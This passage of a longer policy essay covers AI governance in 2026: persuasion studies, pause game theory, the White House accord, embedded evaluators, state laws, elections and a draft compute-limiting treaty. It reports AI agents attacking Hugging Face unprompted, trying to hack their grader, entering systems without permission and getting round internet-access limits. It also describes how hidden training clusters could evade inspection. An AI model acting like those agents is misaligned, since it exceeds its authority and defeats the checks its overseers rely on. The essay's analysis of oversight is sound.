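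American parties may also be starting to divide over AI. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans. The two surveys used different questions, so they don't prove that opinion has shifted.

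Democrats and Republicans still agree on much about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, they were only one point apart on delaying AI smarter than humans until companies can control it. But if one party championed a pause, supporters of the other might reject it out of loyalty, and new evidence would then persuade fewer of them. Campaigners for and against limits on AI should therefore seek allies in both parties early.

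The industry can also pay to promote its views. Branch and Beller (2026), in *Expert Predictions on What's at Stake in AI Policy in 2026*, write that technology companies have put hundreds of millions of dollars into groups that target lawmakers who advance AI laws. But money can't make people believe every argument. Engagious also tested a script praising AI, and participants doubted many of its promises about health, food and the economy, though a script written by the industry might have been more convincing.

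### AI systems that argue better than people

The companies building superhuman AI also control AI systems that are more persuasive than elite human debaters. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems beat every group of people they faced, moving opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions.

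The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. On average they wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made an AI write as slowly and briefly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and the volunteers could hardly tell which ones were false.

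The effect of talking to an AI also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but it was still detectable when the human persuaders' effect had vanished. The volunteers were paid to take part, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would spend that long with a campaign's chatbot, but hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

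AI developers have a conflict of interest when the argument is about AI itself. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could bias a debate by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. A company could train its chatbot to make a weak case for a ban, and outsiders might not notice. Even if no company did this, people who lost a close vote on AI might believe one had and refuse to accept the result. Cheap AI could also help small protest groups compete with richer opponents, but only if the systems will argue their side properly.

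A short warning may protect voters from AI persuasion better than a label does. Hackenburg and colleagues say that labelling messages as AI-written hasn't made them less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which reading a warning beforehand helped participants resist an AI that tried to change their views. Companies could also let outsiders test whether their chatbots argue equally well for and against limits on AI, and publish the results.

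### Warnings and silence

Warnings of extinction may push a few people towards violence, as the April 2026 attacks suggest, but keeping quiet would also be dangerous. People can't consent to a risk, or vote against it, if the experts who know most about it won't tell them. If those experts played down the danger and an accident then revealed it, the public would have good reason to distrust their other assurances. The public would also become frightened suddenly, as in de Garis's 2001 story, perhaps with little time left to agree on anything. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) makes a similar point about social media, where governments did little while the companies expanded, and a public backlash followed.

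The experiment with hopeful messages suggests that experts may win more support for regulation by also explaining what people can peacefully do about the danger than by only frightening them.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence, question experts and recommend a policy. Its members can work out a compromise that neither camp has proposed, whereas de Garis's audiences had to pick one of two slogans.

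Ireland used a citizens' assembly to deal with abortion, which many people on both sides treat as a sacred issue. In 2017 the assembly of 99 people recommended legalising it in a wide range of circumstances, and the following year 66 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. France's climate assembly went less well. President Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", but rejected or weakened many of them, and the members were furious.

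An assembly on AI could easily disappoint people in the same way. About 150 randomly chosen EU citizens met over three months in 2026 to discuss democracy, including the effects of AI, and made 23 recommendations. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the European Commission said only that these would inform its work.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that a hundred randomly selected Americans train for three months and then choose three sets of principles for AI behaviour. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models to follow one of these sets. The plan would give citizens more power over how AI behaves, but it wouldn't let them decide whether anyone should build superhuman AI.

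Whoever chooses the speakers can also influence the outcome. The Harvard audience changed its estimates by 20 points in one event, and different speakers might have moved them the other way. Both builders and opponents should therefore approve the speakers and briefing papers before an assembly starts. The government should also say in advance which recommendations it will put to a vote.

A national citizens' assembly has no authority over foreign companies, so Patel and Wilson (2025) call for a global one in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* Governments would still have to carry out the assembly's decisions.

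### Why a majority may not be enough

Majority support often fails to produce a law. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) lists several American AI bills that failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame senators for holding their main discussions with technology executives in private, so the public never learned why the bills were needed.

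The losing side may not accept the result of a vote. In 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the US presidency after promising to stop slavery from spreading, though not to abolish it where it existed. Seven slave states left the union before he took office, largely because their leaders expected to keep losing power. A landslide Terran victory could frighten Cosmists in the same way and drive them abroad or underground. Terrans would have even more reason to reject a defeat, because they couldn't reverse it at the next election if superhuman AI had already escaped human control.

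Majority support for a compromise is safer, since a compromise leaves both sides with something to lose. In May 1998, 71 percent of voters in Northern Ireland approved the Good Friday Agreement, which let people keep campaigning peacefully to stay in the United Kingdom or to join Ireland. Three months later, a splinter group called the Real IRA killed 29 people with a bomb in the town of Omagh. The agreement survived, and public outrage pushed the group to declare a ceasefire within weeks.

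Public opinion could isolate the bombers because they relied on other people for recruits, money and places to hide. A small group able to build superhuman AI in secret would need much less help. Persuasion could make such a group unpopular, but somebody would still have to find and stop it.

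## Domestic law and agreements among developers

Domestic laws and agreements among developers can turn the dispute over superhuman AI into one about how fast companies may develop it, who inspects them and what happens to those that break the rules. Builders and opponents would still disagree, but legislatures and courts regularly settle questions like these.

### Why companies don't slow down alone

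Suppose two developers can each pace or race. If both pace, each gets 3, because they have time to make their systems safe and still sell them. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it takes most of the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

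A does better by racing whether B paces (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks this explains why the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter failed. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

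The game changes if the winner of a race could lose control of its own system. Suppose this risk cuts the lone racer's gain from 4 to 2. A now prefers to pace if B paces, since 3 is more than 2, but still prefers to race if B races. If A thinks B will pace with probability *q*, pacing is worth 3*q* to A on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Pacing is better only if *q* is above one half, so both companies will keep pacing only while each thinks the other will probably pace too.

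Trust is harder to maintain among more companies. Suppose that each rival has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word, and that one company racing would ruin the agreement. A company with one rival should keep to the agreed pace. With seven rivals, the chance that all of them keep their word falls to 48 percent, so the company should race.

In the original game, a penalty above 1 makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does, so it can work even if developers don't trust each other. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be above 2. A pledge that nobody checks or enforces doesn't change the payoffs.

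Anthropic's record shows how such a pledge can fail. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Critics could fairly conclude that a company will keep such a promise only until doing so puts it at a disadvantage. But in June, according to Felstead, the company's research institute wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that pausing alone would only change which developer led. A company in the second game would behave this way if it didn't trust its rivals.

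### From the summer's intrusions to the White House

The events of 2026 were a partial test of de Garis's 2001 story, in which a harmful incident leads the public to demand a ban. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that nobody had asked them to attack these targets, and that they also tried to hack the system grading them. Anthropic has since reported four cases of its models getting into other people's systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed an incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The July attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

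The companies responded by pausing training. In August OpenAI said it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after one of its agents got round limits on internet access, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Each company decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to restart, and restarting too early might have embarrassed it but wouldn't have broken any agreement.

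An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei used the same phrase in his September essay. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in July could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when AI systems were too weak to misbehave in ways worth studying, but that an extra year or two now would let researchers learn from systems that do.

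Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He doesn't want to halt training. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said research probably wouldn't slow down but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them from the public wouldn't have prevented the July attack, because the agents were still in testing.

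President Trump refused to slow down, according to the commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But on 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Each company promised to:

- monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems;
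- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

The accord has no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose a lenient one. A company that breaks the accord faces no new legal penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A company could keep all four promises and still race, because none of them limits how capable a system can become or how quickly a company can build it.

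### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company's most dangerous system may also be one it uses internally and hasn't released. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator that wants to do embedded work, but the July attack supports its argument.

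Anthropic began admitting evaluators in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (Infobae, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are designed. It also reports that Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, though it can remove information in a few categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

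OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised in September. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks more like contract work than an audit.

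Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. But bank regulators can order a bank to change what it does, while METR can only publish, so the only penalty it can impose for a breach is bad publicity. That may matter a lot to a company trying to attract cautious customers and staff, but it would matter much less to one that expected to reach superhuman AI within months.

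The evaluators could still help developers trust each other. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might one day tell each company whether the other is keeping an agreement to pace development. It can't do that yet, because no such agreement exists and its access at the two companies differs. Such an agreement might also be illegal.

### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal regardless of the justification. An agreement between two AI companies to stop developing products could fall into that category.

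Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until researchers had dealt with the danger. According to Felstead, this plan carries little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because then no agreement exists. A formal contract between the companies would be the riskiest version. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

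Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating make an agreement trustworthy, but they also make it look illegal because they are evidence that competitors made a deal. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost an antitrust case could owe three times the damage it caused, and even a company that expected to win might not want to spend years in court.

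This uncertainty already affects much smaller forms of cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google weren't sure what they could lawfully tell each other about attempts to copy their models. An earlier article in Lawfare suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise in guidance to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Guidance would help, but it wouldn't stop private lawsuits or bind state attorneys general.

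Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their systems reach specified danger thresholds. Companies that stop because the law requires it aren't conspiring with their competitors. A law could also punish a developer that kept going after the others stopped, which a voluntary agreement can't do. In June he thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon.

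Amodei called for a law of this kind in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how far AI can take over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects mainly to how the law would be enforced, worries that a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough.

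### State laws

California and New York have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents and will face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

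These penalties are too small to deter a company that expects to gain a lot by racing. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. By comparison, the European Union can fine developers of general-purpose AI up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue, or up to $600 million for the same company.

The state laws mostly require companies to disclose their safety plans, and largely let them decide what the plans should be. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from the policy it actually follows. Still, the attorney general can hold a company to a public plan, but not to a private promise.

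California first tried a stronger law, SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. OpenAI and, at first, Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic later wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company wasn't certain, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, then wrote SB 53, which industry found much easier to accept.

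### Money and votes in November

Groups on both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, whose backers include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules and spent at least $54 million. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. But many of the 41 had safe seats and would have won anyway.

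Close races are better evidence of what the money achieved. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 close races that had a result by the following morning. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of them. Those groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. These totals include cryptocurrency money, so they don't show what AI money alone achieved.

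The industry's biggest success came in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary. Public First spent $15 million to help him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. In November, Wiener won a seat in Congress, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law.

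Democrats won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about data centres helped decide key races. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that Sherrod Brown made opposition to data centres central to his Ohio campaign and defeated Republican senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers." Democrats also did well for other reasons, so nobody can say how many seats AI decided. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that some of the winners plan to use their new powers to investigate technology companies.

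Congress can hold hearings without Trump's agreement, but it probably can't pass a law without it. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto them. So the AI industry can still block regulation even if the candidates it backs lose badly.

Local voters, who had more direct power, considered 41 measures on data centres in ten states and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. In Ohio, the towns of Urbana and Hubbard each approved a ban with more than three-quarters of the vote. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Most limits are milder. Many apply only to centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and some last only 180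 days.

These rules bind anyone who wants to build in the area, and local officials enforce them by refusing permits, which is a stronger penalty than any in the White House accord. But a company can build in another town, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The votes may even make existing data centres more valuable by making new sites scarcer. Residents who won a vote and then see a data centre built anyway will be angrier than before.

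The votes still matter for preventing violence. Seven months after someone shot at a councillor's home in Indianapolis over a data centre, opponents of data centres won almost everywhere they put the issue to a vote.

The events of 2026 are mixed evidence for de Garis's forecast. The incidents helped turn several builders into advocates of slowing down, which he didn't foresee. Voters also punished candidates close to the industry that year, though many of those voters were thinking about electricity and water. But by early December no American law banned or capped superhuman AI. De Garis could fairly reply that nobody had died, and that he tied the demand for a ban to the severity of the incident. So we can't learn from 2026 what a deadly incident would do.

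### Objections from builders and opponents

Many builders think regulation would do more harm than the machines. Neil Chilson (2025), of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, told a congressional committee that overregulation was the biggest threat to America's "vibrant competition" in AI. Strict rules could give a few giants even more power, because a start-up can't hire a hundred compliance lawyers as Google can. California partly addresses this problem by reserving its strictest duties for companies with large revenues, but a growing company's costs would still jump when it crossed the threshold.

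Builders also suspect that the companies asking for regulation want to hold back their rivals. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse him of this. Anthropic would gain if the law forced its competitors to admit evaluators, as it already does, and it helps fund a group that elects sympathetic lawmakers. These interests don't show that the rules are bad, but they are a good reason for people outside the company to write them and to ask which of them would burden Anthropic.

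Another common proposal is to punish harmful uses of AI and leave development alone. This would work for fraud or a deliberate cyberattack, where a person has chosen to do harm. It would work poorly for the July attack, because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but argues that liability isn't enough to keep people safe. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and in a smaller catastrophe a company couldn't pay for damage that exceeded its assets.

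Companies that operate across the country also complain about having to follow different laws in different states. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes whether federal law should override state laws as a central dispute between the campaign groups. A single standard would be simpler, and a good one could be stricter than what most states have, but Congress could cancel the state laws and put very little in their place. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws that offered nothing in return. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz would let Congress override the states on matters such as deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier AI.

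The most serious moral objection to delay is that people would die whom AI could have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to six million more deaths. But if eight billion people would otherwise face a risk of extinction, a delay that reduced that risk by more than about one in 1,300 would be expected to save more than six million lives. So someone who takes the risk seriously can favour a delay without ignoring the sick. The delay does have to make people safer, though, and it wouldn't if companies spent the extra year selling products instead of studying their systems.

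Opponents of superhuman AI object that pacing is far too weak. A Terran would say that it only delays disaster, and that the audits make continued development look respectable. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic, by racing to build superhuman AI in order to set an example of safety, encourages its rivals to race too. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. Amodei has said only that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. Opponents still have a reason to support pacing laws, because a ban would need the same inspectors and penalties.

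Finally, many builders argue that American restraint would give China the lead. Trump said when he signed the accord that there would be "a winner and a loser". Amodei shares some of this fear, and says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He proposes keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and making American models harder to steal or copy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. America could then slow down without falling behind. But these measures make China less willing to cooperate. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

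The size of America's lead limits how long it could slow down without falling behind. Suppose it is eight months ahead and cuts its speed by half, while China carries on as before. Its lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after 16 months. The lead might last longer because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from, or disappear sooner if China sped up or stole a finished model. American law could therefore slow development for a while, but a much longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

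## Negotiating and checking an international agreement

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a treaty led by the United States and China. Unlike most calls for a treaty, it specifies what countries would have to do. Scher and colleagues admit that governments aren't ready to sign the treaty, and they treat its numbers as guesses that negotiators would revise.

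### What the draft would forbid

Members would promise not to build superhuman AI, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the working limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train one:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** nobody may train a new model.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴:** developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors can examine the code and data, and allow only methods on an approved list.
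- **Below 10²²:** anyone may train without asking.
- **Further training of models that already exist:** the limit is 10²³.

Some developers had already passed the top limit. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they chose a limit well below the level they consider dangerous. People could keep using existing AI, and companies could train larger systems for self-driving cars or medicine if the treaty's technical staff agreed.

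The draft would also require any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be kept in a declared building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. Owners could keep their chips and run existing AI on them, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving the chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

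The most controversial article restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and designs for faster AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think it's necessary here because researchers keep finding ways to build more capable AI with the same amount of computation.

### Who decides, and how a country could leave

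An executive council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. Other countries could attend a review every three years and suggest amendments, but they couldn't vote on them. In an emergency, a technical body under the council could immediately change the limits for up to 30 days.

Any member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. The host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and no country would face more than 20 surprise inspections a year. But the council would have to approve each one unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. That rule is much better, but it might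 not be enough, because no country has ever requested a surprise inspection under that convention.

A country could leave the agreement after a year's notice. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A country leaving in order to race would be the least likely to comply. The draft allows other members to use force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues also mention a stronger safeguard, in which the American and Chinese governments could each permanently switch off the other's data centres. This would address the commitment problem better than a promise, but each government would fear that the other might use the switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

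### Finding the chips and checking what they do

Inspectors would begin by counting chips. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Inspectors could add up all the chips these companies have sold, subtract any that have been destroyed, and compare the result with the chips that countries have registered. Any missing chips would have been lost, smuggled or hidden.

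The gap could be large at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. China also makes its own AI chips, which don't appear in foreign companies' sales records.

The next step is to find the missing chips. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts, as much as a small city, even before cooling. Satellites can photograph the power lines such a site needs. Inspectors might also have to visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check for hidden chips. To find small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, informers, undercover purchases and payments to owners who come forward. The draft is inconsistent about the deadline for registering clusters. Its text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but its timetable puts registration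 of the 16-chip clusters in the second year.

Once the chips are in declared buildings, inspectors can count them, seal the equipment and install cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

Inspectors then have to tell whether the chips are training a new AI or running an existing one. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange far more data with each other during training than when answering users' questions. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slow cables that make large training runs impractical. They could also measure electricity use and network traffic.

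Inspectors could also check the owner's records. The owner would log every job, and inspectors would rerun a random sample to see whether they got the same results. If 5 percent of the logged jobs were fakes covering for secret training, an inspector who reran 60 jobs would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of missing all the fakes. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a similar system in 2023, in which chips would save regular snapshots of the model during training. But the log has to account for all of each chip's time, and inspectors can't sample the records of a chip they don't know about. If inspectors couldn't get enough assurance in any of these ways, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

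Chips that could securely report what they were doing would make inspections less intrusive. In 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist tampering by a government afraid of getting caught. Scher and colleagues knew of little progress since then, so inspectors would have to be physically present at first.

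These methods have two serious weaknesses. The draft lets countries limit foreign inspectors' access to military and intelligence data centres, which are obvious places to hide a project. It also concentrates on training, because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues weren't convinced that existing AI could help much with building superhuman AI. A year later, Dario Amodei claimed that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which suggests that this view is already out of date. If so, inspectors would also have to check what people ask existing AI systems to do, which would be much more intrusive than checking cables.

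The research ban needs inspectors too. They would interview AI researchers, keep track of where they work and station auditors in former AI laboratories. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for a government to track. Members would also offer asylum to anyone who exposed a secret project, and to their family.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

The draft leaves 16-chip clusters unmonitored because they would take a long time to reach the training limit. That time is the training limit divided by the cluster's actual speed, which is the number of chips times the operations each can do per second times the share of that speed each reaches in practice.

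An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that some developers use to save time. Scher and colleagues assume it reaches half that speed in practice:

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

The same cluster would reach 10²², the point at which developers need approval, in about a week. Larger clusters are much faster, but they're also easier to find:

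| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 4 months | Hard |
| 16 | 2 years | Very hard |

Better algorithms weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain in efficiency every year, which roughly matches Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. After one year of progress at that rate, 16 chips could match today's two-year run in eight months. After three years they would need 27 days, and after four years, nine days. After two and a half years, a single chip could do what 16 do now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have been worth about two years of ordinary progress.

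The draft has a large safety margin, since nobody thinks that 10²⁴ operations would produce superhuman AI today. Suppose it would take 10²⁷. A 16-chip cluster would then need 2,000 years. If efficiency tripled every year, the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and the cluster could then finish in two years. If the research ban cut the yearly gain to 20 percent, the requirement would take 38 years to fall that far. How long the treaty would remain effective therefore depends mostly on the research ban, which is the hardest part to enforce.

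Small clusters may improve more slowly than this. In late 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain in efficiency appears only in very large training runs. But a cheat could start with a fairly capable model that anyone can download, and these models will get better the longer governments wait to sign. Sixteen chips could reach the draft's limit for further training of an existing model in 73 days.

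### De Garis's objections to a ban

De Garis expected countries that depended on the industry, such as Japan, to refuse a ban. The draft tries to make joining more attractive by letting only members buy AI chips. It would treat Taiwan, which makes most of these chips, much as the nuclear treaties do. Taiwan accepts inspections even though it isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

This could work on a country that needs to import chips. It would work less well on one that had already stockpiled them, because a country that ignores the limits doesn't need the newest chips when everyone else has stopped. It wouldn't work on the United States, which dominates the industry, because no other country is in a position to embargo it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country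 might take a couple of years to catch up. A ban could therefore begin without every country, but the others would need to join before long.

De Garis also expected builders to move abroad or go underground. A researcher who moves can't easily take a data centre, but can take knowledge or a stolen model. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took uranium-enrichment designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which later built a bomb. Governments can reduce this danger by offering researchers good alternative work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western countries and Japan helped set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful work, so that they wouldn't have to sell their skills elsewhere. An AI treaty should include a similar fund from the start, because it would put thousands of well-paid people out of work.

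De Garis's strongest objection was that a ban would need a police state able to search suspected Cosmists' homes for laboratories. That isn't true yet, because a computer in a basement is too slow to be dangerous. Satellites would never spot sixteen H100s, which use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, but they wouldn't need to. If algorithms kept improving, though, governments would eventually have to choose between searching homes and giving up the ban. Scher and colleagues accept this, and say that monitoring consumer computers would be wrong even if it were possible.

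They propose the research ban to avoid that choice. Governments would watch several thousand specialists now to avoid watching millions of households later. The ban would still mean tracking where law-abiding people work and punishing some of them for publishing ideas, and an authoritarian government could easily abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues reply that superhuman AI could give a handful of people far more power than inspectors would have. That's a good reply if the alternative is a race, but it doesn't help a democracy decide which papers a scientist may publish. Member countries should therefore have courts that can overrule the inspectors.

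### Looser agreements

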